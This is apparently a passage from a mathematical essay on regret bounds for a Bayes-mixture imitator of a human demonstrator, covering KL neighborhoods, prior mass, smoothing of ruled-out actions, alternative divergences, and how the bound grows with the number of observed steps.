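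### Averaging over the whole prior

The neighborhood has a sharp edge. A policy just inside counts in full, and a policy just outside doesn't count at all. A smoother version of the bound counts every policy, discounted by the exponential of its total divergence:

$$R_n \;\le\; -\ln \int e^{-D_n(\pi)}\, w(d\pi).$$

A policy that matches the demonstrator exactly counts at full weight, one 1 nat away in total counts at 37%, and one 10 nats away counts at 0.005%.

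Haussler and Opper (1996), in *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions*, give a proof of this form, and trace a similar result to an early technical report of Barron's. Write $u(\pi) = \ln\big(\pi(a_{1:n})/\pi^d(a_{1:n})\big)$ for the log ratio between a candidate and the demonstrator on a particular history. Then

$$R_n = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \int e^{u(\pi)}\, w(d\pi)\right] \;\le\; -\ln \int e^{\mathbb{E}[u(\pi)]}\, w(d\pi) = -\ln \int e^{-D_n(\pi)}\, w(d\pi).$$

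The inequality is Jensen's again. The log of an average of exponentials is a convex function of the exponents, so moving the expectation inside, onto the exponents, cannot increase the log. Haussler and Opper assume independent observations and leave other cases for future work, but their argument for this upper bound uses independence only in its last line, to replace the total divergence with $n$ times the divergence per step. Without that replacement, the argument also covers demonstrators whose actions depend on the past.

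An inequality in Zhang (2006), in *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy*, shows how the two bounds are related. For any probability distribution $v$ over policies,

$$-\ln \int e^{-D_n(\pi)}\, w(d\pi) \;\le\; \int D_n(\pi)\, v(d\pi) + \mathrm{KL}(v \,\|\, w).$$

The right-hand side is the average mismatch under $v$ plus a penalty for how far $v$ departs from the prior. If $v$ is the prior restricted to a neighborhood $B_\varepsilon$ and renormalized, the penalty is exactly $-\ln w(B_\varepsilon)$ and the average mismatch is at most $n\varepsilon$, which gives the neighborhood bound. The smoother bound is therefore at least as tight as the neighborhood bound at every radius. The two sides are equal when $v$ is proportional to the prior times $e^{-D_n(\pi)}$.

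In the one-probability example, part of the improvement comes from charging for the average mismatch in the interval instead of the mismatch at its edges. The average is a third of the maximum, so we can afford a wider interval. The best radius becomes 0.0015 and the bound falls from 4.0 to 3.5 nats. Replacing the interval with the best $v$, which is a bell curve centered near 0.3, lowers it to

$$-\ln \sqrt{\frac{2\pi \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{1000}} \approx 3.3 \text{ nats},$$

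where $\pi$ is the number 3.14, not a policy.

The actual regret is lower still. For a smooth family with $k$ unknown parameters and independent observations, Clarke and Barron's 1990 paper determined it up to an error that vanishes as $n$ grows. As Haussler and Opper report it,

$$R_n \approx \frac{k}{2}\ln\frac{n}{2\pi} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\det J - \ln w(\theta^*) - \frac{k}{2}.$$

Here $w(\theta^*)$ is the prior density at the true parameters. The matrix $J$ is the Fisher information, which measures how quickly the divergence grows as the parameters move away from their true values. With one parameter, a uniform prior and $J = 1/(0.3 \times 0.7)$, the formula gives 2.8 nats.

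We can check this directly. The mixture gives a sequence with $m$ choices of action 1 a probability of $1/\big((n+1)\binom{n}{m}\big)$, so the regret is $\ln(n+1)$ minus the entropy of $m$, which is the average log loss when predicting $m$ from its true distribution. For 1,000 steps, the regret is $6.91 - 4.09 = 2.82$ nats.

The missing half nat, or $k/2$ in general, is the mixture's gain from fitting the observed data. If the demonstrator happens to choose action 1 on 310 of the 1,000 steps, candidates near 0.31 predict those steps better than the true value does, which lowers the mixture's loss. Both bounds leave out this gain because they average each candidate's loss over all possible histories before combining the candidates. The same half nat per parameter appears in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures* (Takeuchi and Barron, 2024) as the gap between two kinds of worst-case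 expected regret, one measured against the true distribution and the other against the best-fitting candidate in hindsight.

The smoother bound is exact for the demonstrator who always says yes, because only one sequence of answers is possible. Here $e^{-D_n}$ is $\theta^n$, which averages $1/(n+1)$ under the uniform prior, so the bound equals the true regret of $\ln(n+1)$.

Haussler and Opper also prove a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller measure of divergence in the exponent. For a smooth family with $k$ parameters, the lower bound is only about $0.69k$ nats below the upper bound. So a prior with little mass near the demonstrator usually does lead to a large regret, not just a loose upper bound. However, the lower bound applies to most demonstrators drawn from the imitator's prior, and a human isn't drawn from that prior.

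### Mixtures that beat their members

Some sets of policies predict well together even though every member predicts badly alone. In the previous section's example, a coin flip decides which of two colleagues handles every request. Suppose one colleague says yes with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The demonstrator is a policy that is equally likely to be either colleague's. Each colleague's policy is badly wrong half the time and diverges from the demonstrator by about 0.88 nats per step on average, so a small KL neighborhood of the demonstrator contains neither policy.

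But the demonstrator is an equal mixture of the two colleagues, so Hutter's bound for weighted averages applies. With a prior weight of 1/4 on each colleague, the regret is at most $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats, however long the imitator watches. Using a neighborhood wide enough to include both colleagues would instead give a bound that grows by 0.88 nats at every step.

The neighborhood proof misses this when it applies Jensen's inequality, which replaces the mixture's log loss with the average log loss of its members. Sancetta states a weaker condition that skips the step. Take any set $A$ of policies, and let $\xi_A$ be the mixture over $A$ alone, with the prior renormalized. If the total divergence of $\xi_A$ from the demonstrator is at most $n\varepsilon$, then

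$$R_n \;\le\; n\varepsilon - \ln w(A).$$

Every KL neighborhood with positive prior mass satisfies the condition, because a mixture's divergence from the demonstrator is at most the average divergence of its members. The example of the colleagues shows that other sets can satisfy it too. A person whose mood isn't recorded is a similar case, since the policies for good days and bad days may fit the person's behavior only when combined.

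Sancetta still uses the neighborhood condition by default, because the two conditions take almost the same work to check in practice and some of the paper's later theorems need the stronger one. It is also easier to judge whether a prior puts mass near a human's policy than whether some collection of wrong policies would average out to it.

Averaging can't make up for a lack of prior mass. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2016) describes candidate sets for which, when the data come from a source outside the set, some predictor does as well in the long run as any candidate, yet every Bayes mixture of the candidates does worse by a large constant per step. Any such set must be uncountable, because in a countable set the best candidate can have positive prior weight, which limits the mixture's extra loss to a fixed number of nats that becomes negligible per step. In Ryabko's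 sets, whatever the prior, there is some source for which the prior mass of the policies that predict about as well as the best candidate shrinks exponentially with $n$. Ryabko recommends a class large enough to include the true source, even if that makes the worst-case error larger.

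## Which policies count as near the demonstrator?

The neighborhood $B_\varepsilon$ contains the policies that give the demonstrator's actions nearly as much probability as the demonstrator does. For one action $a$ after one history $h$, define the log ratio

$$X = \ln \frac{\pi^d(a \mid h)}{\pi(a \mid h)}.$$

$X$ is positive when the candidate $\pi$ gave the action too little probability, and negative when it gave too much. The KL divergence per step is the average of $X$ over the histories and actions that the demonstrator produces, so the divergence is one-sided. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, point out that it penalizes a model for giving too little probability to what actually happens, rather than for mismatch in general.

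If the demonstrator says yes half the time, a radius of 0.001 nats per step admits candidates that say yes with a probability between about 0.478 and 0.522. By Pinsker's inequality, when the divergence on a step is at most 0.001 nats, the candidate's probability for any event on that step differs from the demonstrator's by at most about 0.022. Gilardoni generalized the inequality to a family of divergences, as van Erven and Harremoës report in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012).

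But the radius limits only the average divergence, so a candidate can still be badly wrong in rare situations. Suppose a driver meets a hazard once in 10,000 steps and always brakes for it. A candidate that matches the driver everywhere else can have a divergence of 10 nats at the hazard and still average only 0.001 nats per step. That candidate would brake about once in every 22,000 times it met the hazard.

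### Actions the candidate rules out

Suppose the demonstrator says a certain word once in a billion words. A candidate copies the demonstrator in every other respect but gives this word zero probability. Then $X$ is infinite whenever the word comes up, so its average is infinite too. The candidate is outside every neighborhood, although the word has only a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in the next thousand words.

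A tiny probability has a very different effect from zero. If the candidate gives the word a probability of $10^{-20}$, the log ratio is 25.3 when the word appears, but the divergence is only $2.4 \times 10^{-8}$ nats per word.

This sensitivity to rare events also makes the divergence hard to measure. Aiyer and colleagues prove that no procedure can use a finite sample to reliably rank models by KL divergence, even approximately. In their construction, two models differ only in which of two rare events they assign a near-zero probability. If an event's true probability is $10^{-9}$ and the wrong model assigns it $e^{-10^9}$, the divergence is about 1 nat, but the event would be absent from 99.9% of samples of a million observations.

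With continuous actions, the prior mass of every neighborhood can be zero even when the imitator learns well. Kleijn and Zhao (2017), in *Criteria for posterior consistency and convergence at a rate*, describe distributions that cover an interval of known width but unknown position. For example, a driver's steering angle might always be a uniform random draw from a window one degree wide. A candidate with a slightly shifted window excludes some of the angles the driver uses, so it is infinitely far away. If the imitator has a uniform prior over 10 degrees of window positions, the neighborhood bound is infinite. But the Bayes mixture again predicts much better than its members. Its regret after 1,000 steps is only about 8.8 nats, because some candidates' windows always contain every angle so far.

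The usual repair is smoothing, which mixes a little of the uniform distribution into each candidate:

$$\pi_\lambda(a \mid h) = (1-\lambda)\,\pi(a \mid h) + \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{A}|},$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. Each smoothed candidate keeps the prior weight of the original. No action now has a probability below $\lambda/|\mathcal{A}|$, so the log ratio never exceeds $\ln(|\mathcal{A}|/\lambda)$. Smoothing also adds at most $-\ln(1-\lambda)$, or about $\lambda$, to the log loss on any step.

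If the demonstrator takes the ruled-out action with probability $r$ per step, and the candidate is otherwise a perfect copy, its divergence after smoothing is at most

$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, \lambda) + r \ln |\mathcal{A}|,$$

where the first term compares two coins with biases $r$ and $\lambda$. The table gives the cost for the once-in-a-billion word, with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and the same 470 million words of lifetime speech as before.

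| $\lambda$ | Divergence per word, at most | Total over a lifetime, at most | Largest possible log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-12}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{-8}$ nats | 7.8 nats | 38.5 |
| $10^{-9}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$ nats | 5.1 nats | 31.5 |
| $10^{-6}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ nats | 470 nats | 24.6 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.001 nats | 470,000 nats | 17.7 |

The best choice is $\lambda = r$. Nobody knows $r$ in advance, but guessing too low is much safer than guessing too high. A $\lambda$ a thousand times too small adds less than 3 nats over a lifetime, while one a thousand times too large adds more than 460.

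*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses a different kind of smoothing, which mixes a model with the uniform distribution over whole sequences. If no ruled-out word appears, this adds very little loss, about $\lambda$ nats once per sequence instead of once per step. But if one does appear, the model's share of the probability drops to zero, and the uniform part must account for the entire sequence. For a sequence of 1,000 words, this can add more than 10,000 nats. Even if it happens in only one sequence in a million, the average is about $10^{-5}$ nats per word, roughly a thousand times the loss added by word-by-word smoothing. Adding the uniform policy to the class as one extra candidate has the same weakness.

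Language models normally don't need this repair, because they use a softmax, which exponentiates each token's score and divides by the total. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that in a simplified model of this kind, every token has a probability of at least $e^{-2b}/|\mathcal{A}|$ if all scores lie between $-b$ and $b$. With $b = 10$ and 50,000 tokens, the log ratio is at most about 30.8.

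### Actions the demonstrator never takes

Now suppose a candidate copies the demonstrator with probability $1-\delta$ at each step, and otherwise does something the demonstrator never does. It gives each of the demonstrator's actions $1-\delta$ times the right probability, so the log ratio is the same at every step:

$$X = -\ln(1-\delta) \approx \delta.$$

At a radius of 0.001, $\delta$ can be as large as 0.0009995, so the neighborhood contains policies that do something the demonstrator would never do about once in a thousand steps. If each step is a word, a person who speaks 16,000 words a day would say about 16 such words a day.

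Which foreign action a candidate takes doesn't affect how close it is to the demonstrator. If one candidate sometimes swerves into oncoming traffic and another honks for no reason equally often, they are equally close to a careful driver. The careful driver's record contains neither action, so log loss on that record can't distinguish the two candidates.

### Histories the demonstrator never reaches

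A candidate has zero divergence from the demonstrator if the two differ only on histories the demonstrator never produces. Suppose a sales representative never insults clients. Two candidates write exactly the same emails as the representative, but if the history contained an insult, one would apologize and the other would send more insults. Both have zero divergence because no such history arises while the representative is writing.

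Suppose the same candidates also send insults themselves, each with probability 0.001 per email. The divergence is still about 0.001 nats per email, whether the candidate apologizes afterward or never writes a normal email again. The average only includes histories without an insult, so it omits what follows one, which matters once the imitator acts alone.

Which histories arise also depends on the environment. If a driver only drives on dry roads, candidates that differ from the driver only on snow have zero divergence, which becomes positive once the driver's histories include snow. The environment's probabilities cancel out of the log ratio, as before, but they still determine how much each history counts in the average. The same prior can therefore put much more mass near the same driver in one climate than in another. A narrower range of experience helps the regret bound because more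 policies count as near.

### Deterministic demonstrators

If the demonstrator always takes a single action $a^*$ after a given history, the divergence on that step is $-\ln \pi(a^* \mid h)$, which is the candidate's log loss. A radius of 0.001 then requires the candidate to give the right action a probability of about 99.9% on a typical step, so every policy near a deterministic demonstrator copies it with occasional errors.

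These errors add more KL divergence than errors about a random demonstrator's probabilities. Moving a probability from 0.5 to 0.478 adds 0.001 nats, but moving it from 1 to 0.978 adds 0.022 nats. The divergence grows with the square of the error near 0.5 and in proportion to the error near certainty.

When the demonstrator and the candidates are all deterministic, a larger radius does not improve the neighborhood bound. A candidate that matches the demonstrator on every history that can arise has a divergence of zero. Any other candidate eventually assigns probability zero to an action the demonstrator takes, which makes its divergence infinite. The neighborhood therefore contains the same policies at every radius.

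Smoothing helps here as well. If a deterministic candidate picks the right word out of 50,000 on 99% of steps, moving 1% of its probability from its chosen word equally to all the others gives it a divergence of 0.16 nats per word. A candidate that is right on 99.9% of steps, with 0.1% moved, has a divergence of 0.019 nats per word. Both are well outside a radius of 0.001, even though most people would call the second an excellent imitation.

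### Other measures of distance

Other common measures of distance summarize the log ratio $X$ differently. Write $p$ for the demonstrator's distribution on a step and $q$ for the candidate's, with averages taken under $p$:

| Measure | Definition | In terms of $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger distance, $H^2$ | $\sum_a \big(\sqrt{p(a)} - \sqrt{q(a)}\big)^2$ | $2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[e^{-X/2}]$ |
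| KL divergence | $\sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$ | $\mathbb{E}[X]$ |
| Chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$ | $\sum_a \frac{(p(a) - q(a))^2}{q(a)}$ | $\mathbb{E}[e^X] - 1$ |
| Largest log ratio | $\ln \max_a \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$ | $\max X$ |

Van Erven and Harremoës show that these measures have a fixed order:

$$H^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{KL} \;\le\; \ln(1+\chi^2) \;\le\; \max X.$$

A small value of any of them guarantees a small value of everything to its left. The reverse isn't true, because the measures further to the right are more sensitive to rare, large log ratios:

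| Candidate | $H^2$ | KL | $\ln(1+\chi^2)$ | $\max X$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes 52% of the time instead of 50% | 0.0004 | 0.0008 | 0.0016 | 0.041 |
| Takes a foreign action with probability 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Gives a one-in-a-billion action a probability of $10^{-20}$ | $10^{-9}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{-8}$ | 4.6 | 25.3 |
| Gives that action zero probability | $10^{-9}$ | $\infty$ | $\infty$ | $\infty$ |

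The log ratio is constant for the foreign action, so its average equals its maximum and the measures give the same value. Switching to a stricter measure would therefore not exclude such policies.

The proof of the neighborhood bound requires a limit on the average log ratio, which is the KL divergence. Limiting $\ln(1+\chi^2)$ or the largest log ratio also limits this average, so the proof still works, but fewer policies qualify and the bound is higher. In the earlier example of a demonstrator who chooses action 1 with probability 0.3, the best bound over 1,000 steps is 4.0 nats with KL divergence, 4.4 with $\ln(1+\chi^2)$ and 7.9 with the largest log ratio.

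The largest log ratio gives a stronger guarantee in return. Let $A$ be the set of policies whose log ratio is at most $\varepsilon$ on every step. On any history, each of them gives the demonstrator's actions at least $e^{-n\varepsilon}$ times the probability that the demonstrator does. Dropping all other policies from the mixture leaves

$$\xi(a_{1:n}) \;\ge\; w(A)\, e^{-n\varepsilon}\, \pi^d(a_{1:n}).$$

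The imitator's extra loss is then at most $n\varepsilon - \ln w(A)$ on every history, not just on average. Sancetta gets a similar guarantee by measuring each policy's log ratio on the observed data, but the neighborhood then depends on the data.

The proof fails if nearness is measured in Hellinger distance. Suppose every candidate matches the demonstrator almost exactly but gives probability zero to the same word, which the demonstrator uses one time in a billion. All the prior mass is then within a squared Hellinger distance of $10^{-9}$ per step from the demonstrator, but the mixture also gives the word probability zero, so its regret is infinite. Kleijn and Zhao prove that the mixture gives positive probability to everything that can happen if the prior puts some mass within every Hellinger distance of the demonstrator, however small. This condition alone doesn't limit the size of the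 regret.

A cap on the probability ratio restores the connection. If $p(a)/q(a)$ never exceeds $W$, an inequality in the proofs of Rohatgi and colleagues implies

$$\mathrm{KL} \;\le\; (4 + \ln W)\, H^2.$$

With a 50,000-word vocabulary and $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, smoothing limits $W$ to at most $5 \times 10^{10}$, and the factor is 28.6. A squared Hellinger distance of 0.000035 per step then guarantees a KL divergence of at most about 0.001.

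Much of the imitation literature uses Hellinger distance because it studies learners that choose a single policy. As Zhang explains, such a learner may choose a policy with infinite KL divergence no matter how much data it has seen. Foster and colleagues use Hellinger distance because its guarantees hold even though log loss is unbounded. A Bayes mixture doesn't depend on any one policy, so its KL divergence can stay finite even when some of its candidates have infinite KL divergence.

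*The Coverage Principle* (2025) keeps the whole distribution of the log ratio instead of reducing it to one number. Its coverage profile is the probability that $p/q$ exceeds a threshold $N$. For the candidate that gives the one-in-a-billion action a probability of $10^{-20}$, the profile is $10^{-9}$ at every threshold between 2 and $10^{11}$. A single point on the profile can't replace KL divergence in the proof because it doesn't show how far the ratio goes above the threshold.

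### Per-step and whole-sequence radii

Authors define the radius in different ways. Sancetta's radius limits the total divergence over the whole sequence, so it equals $n\varepsilon$ in the notation here. Over 1,000 steps, a whole-sequence radius of 0.5 nats is a per-step radius of 0.0005 nats. Mistaking the 0.5 for a per-step radius would allow 500 nats of total divergence. Some authors also square the radius. In a posterior convergence theorem that Kleijn and Zhao quote from Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart, a radius of 0.01 means a divergence of at most 0.0001 nats. That theorem also limits the average of $X^2$, which the regret bound doesn't require.

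The definition of $n$ can also differ. Foster et al. and Rohatgi et al. treat each complete run of a task as one observation, so their $n$ counts runs rather than steps.

Converting between the two kinds of radius is easy for KL divergence because it adds up exactly from step to step. Squared Hellinger distance never exceeds 2, however long the sequence, while chi-squared divergence compounds. The candidate that says yes 52% of the time has a chi-squared divergence of 0.0016 on one step, about 4 over 1,000 independent steps and about 9 million over 10,000. Its KL divergence over the same 10,000 steps is only 8 nats. Rohatgi and colleagues note that applying the cap $W$ to whole sequences can introduce a factor of $W$ raised to the number of steps, which is about $10^{30}$ for $W = 2$ and 100 steps. They therefore apply the cap one step at a time and add up the results.

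## How small should the neighborhood be as observed steps accumulate?

The neighborhood should shrink as observed steps accumulate, giving up prior mass for a closer match to the demonstrator. A mismatch of 0.001 nats per step adds 1 nat to the bound over 1,000 steps and a million nats over a billion, but the term for the neighborhood's prior mass is added only once.

For any fixed radius, the bound $n\varepsilon - \ln w(B_\varepsilon)$ is a straight line when plotted against $n$. The line starts at a height of $-\ln w(B_\varepsilon)$ and rises with slope $\varepsilon$. A large radius gives a low, steep line, and a small radius gives a high, shallow one. The best bound at each $n$ is the lowest line at that point, so it follows steep lines early on and shallower ones later. (This picture assumes that each candidate's average divergence per step stays the same as the record grows, so that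 $w(B_\varepsilon)$ doesn't depend on $n$.)

With a fixed radius, the bound grows linearly with the number of steps. In the earlier example with one unknown probability, a radius of 0.0005 gave the best bound at 1,000 steps, 4.0 nats. After a million steps, the same radius gives 503.5 nats, of which 500 are mismatch, while a radius a thousand times smaller gives 7.5 nats.

If the prior puts some mass within every positive radius, the average regret per step goes to zero, as Sancetta shows. For any positive slope, however small, there is a line with that slope, and its starting height divided by $n$ goes to zero as $n$ grows.

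The exact-weight bound has radius zero, so its line is horizontal. Christiano's estimate puts that line at $7 \times 10^{13}$ nats for a human demonstrator. Suppose an 8-megabyte program stays within 0.001 nats per word of the person's speech. Its line starts at about 44 million nats and crosses the horizontal one after about $7 \times 10^{16}$ words, which would take 12 billion years at 16,000 words a day.

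### When the mass shrinks like a power of the radius

Suppose that the prior mass near the demonstrator is

$$w(B_\varepsilon) = c\,\varepsilon^\lambda,$$

where $c$ and $\lambda$ are positive constants. With $\lambda = 1$, halving the radius halves the mass. With $\lambda = 10$, it divides the mass by 1,024. The bound is then $n\varepsilon - \lambda \ln \varepsilon - \ln c$, and its derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$ is $n - \lambda/\varepsilon$. Setting this to zero gives the best radius and the best bound:

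$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{\lambda}{n}, \qquad R_n \le \lambda \ln\frac{n}{\lambda} + \lambda - \ln c.$$

In a regular model, where every parameter has its own effect on the policy, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters, $K$. As in the one-probability example, a radius of $\varepsilon$ lets each parameter move by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so the volume of the neighborhood is proportional to $\varepsilon^{K/2}$.

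Take a million parameters, a billion steps and $c = 1$. Then $\lambda = 500{,}000$, the best radius is 0.0005, and the bound is

$$500{,}000 \times (\ln 2{,}000 + 1) \approx 4.3 \text{ million nats},$$

or 0.0043 nats per step. Mismatch accounts for 500,000 of these nats, and finding the neighborhood accounts for the other 3.8 million. Another billion steps would add only about 350,000 nats.

Setting $c$ to 1 is a simplification that can change the bound a lot. Suppose the prior is uniform over a million-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the demonstrator is near the middle, and the divergence is half the squared distance from the demonstrator. The neighborhood is then a ball, and in so many dimensions a ball fills a tiny share of the cube. The bound rises to about 9.4 million nats, but the best radius is still 0.0005 because $c$ doesn't affect the bound's derivative with respect to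 the radius.

Neural networks are not regular models, because many different weight settings can give the same policy. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use a result from singular learning theory, the study of such models, in which the volume of the neighborhood scales as

$$\varepsilon^\lambda \left(\ln \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient and $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity. The learning coefficient can be far below half the parameter count, and researchers can estimate it for trained networks.

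A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows why. Each weight has a uniform prior between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator corresponds to $a = b = 0$. If the weights act separately and the divergence is $a^2 + b^2$, the bound after a million steps is 15.1 nats. If only their product affects the policy and the divergence is $a^2b^2$, the bound is 5.6 nats. Either weight can then be large as long as the other is small, so much more of the prior is near the demonstrator, and the exponent $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 1/2.

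Urdshals and colleagues study a two-part code, which first describes one candidate from a finite grid and then uses that candidate to encode the data. For independent data from a source inside the class, the code's excess length grows as $\lambda \ln n - (m-1)\ln\ln n$, plus a bounded term. Their best tolerance also shrinks like $1/n$. A finer grid would separate candidates that $n$ observations can't distinguish.

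If the exact demonstrator has positive prior weight, the neighborhood's prior mass cannot shrink below that weight, so the bound stops growing. Poland and Hutter (2006), in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, describe the same contrast for squared prediction error. A Bayes mixture's total error stays finite when the class is discrete and contains the truth, but usually grows like $\ln n$ when the class is continuous.

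### When the mass shrinks exponentially

Some priors spread over so many possibilities that the mass near the demonstrator falls faster than any power of the radius. Suppose that

$$-\ln w(B_\varepsilon) = \frac{b}{\varepsilon^\mu},$$

with $b$ and $\mu$ positive. The same calculation gives

$$\varepsilon^* = \left(\frac{\mu b}{n}\right)^{1/(\mu+1)}, \qquad R_n \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)(\mu b)^{1/(\mu+1)}\, n^{\mu/(\mu+1)}.$$

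The exponent of $n$ is always below 1, so the average regret per step still falls to zero, but more slowly than before. With $b = \mu = 1$ and a million steps, the best radius is 0.001. The mismatch adds 1,000 nats of regret and finding the neighborhood adds another 1,000, for a total of 2,000 nats, or 0.002 per step.

This can happen when the imitator has to learn a whole curve instead of a fixed list of numbers. For example, a driver's chance of braking might vary smoothly with the distance to the car ahead without following any simple formula. The imitator can always learn finer detail in the curve from more observations. A person's behavior may be like this too, if longer records keep revealing habits that shorter ones missed.

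In *Predictability, complexity and learning* (2001), Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby work out a case where the unknown is a smooth probability density over a single variable. Their prior gives $\mu = 1$, so the regret grows like $\sqrt{n}$. They compare the learner to someone who divides the variable's range into bins and has enough data for about $\sqrt{n}$ of them. From heuristic arguments alone, they expect smoother densities to give lower powers of $n$ and densities over more variables to give higher ones.

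The bound depends strongly on $\mu$. With $b = 1$ and a million steps, it is 189 nats for $\mu = 1/2$ and about 104,000 nats for $\mu = 4$. Halving the average regret takes 4 times as many steps when $\mu = 1$ and 32 times as many when $\mu = 4$.

The actual regret can also grow like $\sqrt{n}$. Haussler and Opper analyze an unknown curve that follows a random walk in continuous time, where each observation is a noisy copy of the whole curve. With a noise level of 1 and a million observations, the regret averaged over curves drawn from the prior is between about 375 and 750 nats by their formulas.

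### When no candidate is close enough

If every candidate diverges from the demonstrator by at least $\varepsilon_0$ nats per step, every neighborhood with a smaller radius is empty, and the bound is at least $n\varepsilon_0$. For example, the candidates might use only the last 1,000 words as context, while the person being imitated often refers to something said before that. If this makes every candidate diverge by at least 0.01 nats per word, the bound over a lifetime of speech is at least 4.7 million nats.

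A small gap may not matter for a long time. If the closest candidate in the million-parameter example is instead 0.001 nats per step away, the mass is $(\varepsilon - 0.001)^\lambda$. The best radius becomes $0.001 + \lambda/n$, and the bound increases by $0.001\,n$. After a billion steps, this adds 1 million nats to the original 4.3 million. The added term doesn't exceed the original bound until about 5 billion steps.

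The gap $\varepsilon_0$ is a lower bound on each candidate's divergence, but not always on the mixture's regret. In the earlier example of two colleagues, who say yes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, one coin flip decides who handles every request. The mixture's total regret stays below $\ln 2$ because its posterior soon concentrates on the colleague who is handling the requests.

Now suppose a new coin flip decides who handles each request. The demonstrator then says yes half the time, independently on every request, and each colleague's policy is 0.51 nats per step away. If the two colleagues are the only candidates, the mixture can't do much better than either of them. Its posterior usually puts most of its weight on whichever colleague better fits the record so far, but that colleague's policy still predicts the next response poorly. The regret therefore really does grow linearly in this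 case. Over 10,000 requests it is about 5,020 nats, close to the 5,108 for either colleague's policy alone.

| Prior mass near the demonstrator | Best radius | Bound over $n$ steps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon^\lambda$ | $\lambda/n$ | $\lambda \ln(n/\lambda) + \lambda$ | $\lambda = 500{,}000$, $n = 10^9$: radius 0.0005, 4.3 million nats, 0.0043 per step |
| $e^{-1/\varepsilon}$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | $2\sqrt{n}$ | $n = 10^6$: radius 0.001, 2,000 nats, 0.002 per step |
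| Zero below $\varepsilon_0$ | At least $\varepsilon_0$ | At least $n\varepsilon_0$ | $\varepsilon_0 = 0.01$, $n = 4.7 \times 10^8$: at least 4.7 million nats, 0.01 per step |

These growth rates describe long records and may not hold for shorter ones. Suppose half the prior mass is 0.01 nats per step from the demonstrator, and a tiny cluster with mass $e^{-1000}$ matches it exactly. The best bound rises by 0.01 nats per step for about the first 100,000 steps, just as it would without the cluster, and then stays at 1,000 nats. Bialek and colleagues warn that a large mass at some distance from the truth can make the behavior at small radii irrelevant, and they expect some learners to improve suddenly after a certain number of examples.

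### The critical prior-mass radius

Zhang defines the critical prior-mass radius as the smallest radius at which the cost of mismatch is at least the cost of finding the neighborhood:

$$\varepsilon_c = \inf\left\{\varepsilon : n\varepsilon \ge -\ln w(B_\varepsilon)\right\}.$$

The critical radius $\varepsilon_c$ is usually the point where the bound's two terms, one for mismatch and one for the neighborhood's prior mass, are equal. At this radius neither term exceeds $n\varepsilon_c$, so the bound is at most $2n\varepsilon_c$. No other radius can give a bound below $n\varepsilon_c$, because a larger one raises the mismatch term above $n\varepsilon_c$ and a smaller one leaves the prior-mass term at $n\varepsilon_c$ or more. The bound at the critical radius is therefore at most twice the best bound that any radius can give.

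With a million parameters, a billion steps and $c = 1$, the critical radius is about 0.0029, nearly six times the best radius. Using the critical radius raises the bound from 4.3 million nats to 5.8 million. The two radii are equal when the negative log mass is $1/\varepsilon$.

A similar trade-off limits how well any imitator can do on average. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (2022) assumes that the truth is drawn from the prior, and analyzes how many nats of information a learner needs to predict it to within $\varepsilon$ per step. If the learner hasn't reached this accuracy after $n$ steps, it has lost at least $n\varepsilon$ nats. If it has, it must have gathered the required information, and in this setting its total prediction error equals the information it has gained. The learner's average regret is therefore at least the smaller of $n\varepsilon$ and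 the required information.

*Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Modern Machine-Learning* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that, for most candidates in the class, no other learner can beat a mixture with a nearly uniform prior. Neither result covers one particular human, and neither does Haussler and Opper's lower bound.

### Why the imitator needn't know the best radius

The radius appears only in the proof, not in the imitator's predictions, so we can choose it after the predictions are made, even if nobody knew beforehand how long the record would be.

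The smoother version of the bound discounts each candidate by $e^{-D_n(\pi)}$ instead of using a radius. When the prior mass shrinks like $\varepsilon^\lambda$, the average divergence per step under the discounted prior is $\lambda/n$, which equals the best radius. Bialek and colleagues compare this to cooling a physical system, with divergence as the energy and $1/n$ as the temperature. As observations accumulate, the temperature falls and candidates closer to the truth dominate. In a large model, the neighborhood's sharp edge loosens the bound only slightly. In the million-parameter example, the smoother bound is lower by only about 7.5 nats out of 4.3 million.

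A learner that has to choose from a finite grid of candidates does need to set the grid's spacing in advance for the number of steps, $n$. In Zhang's analysis, the number of grid points for one unknown probability is proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, which could mean about 32 points for 1,000 steps and 1,000 points for a million. With only 32 points for a million steps, the learner would usually have no candidate close enough to the true probability, and its regret would grow linearly.

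### The next step and changing demonstrators

The slope of the lowest line equals the best radius, so with a million parameters, the bound is growing by only 0.0005 nats per step after a billion steps, compared with an average of 0.0043 so far. The bound limits the imitator's total error, so its growth rate doesn't limit the error at the next step. *A Layered Simplex Architecture for Large Alphabets* (2026) treats the regret on the next symbol separately, as the difference between two successive totals. That difference can exceed the bound's growth even when both totals are within their bounds.

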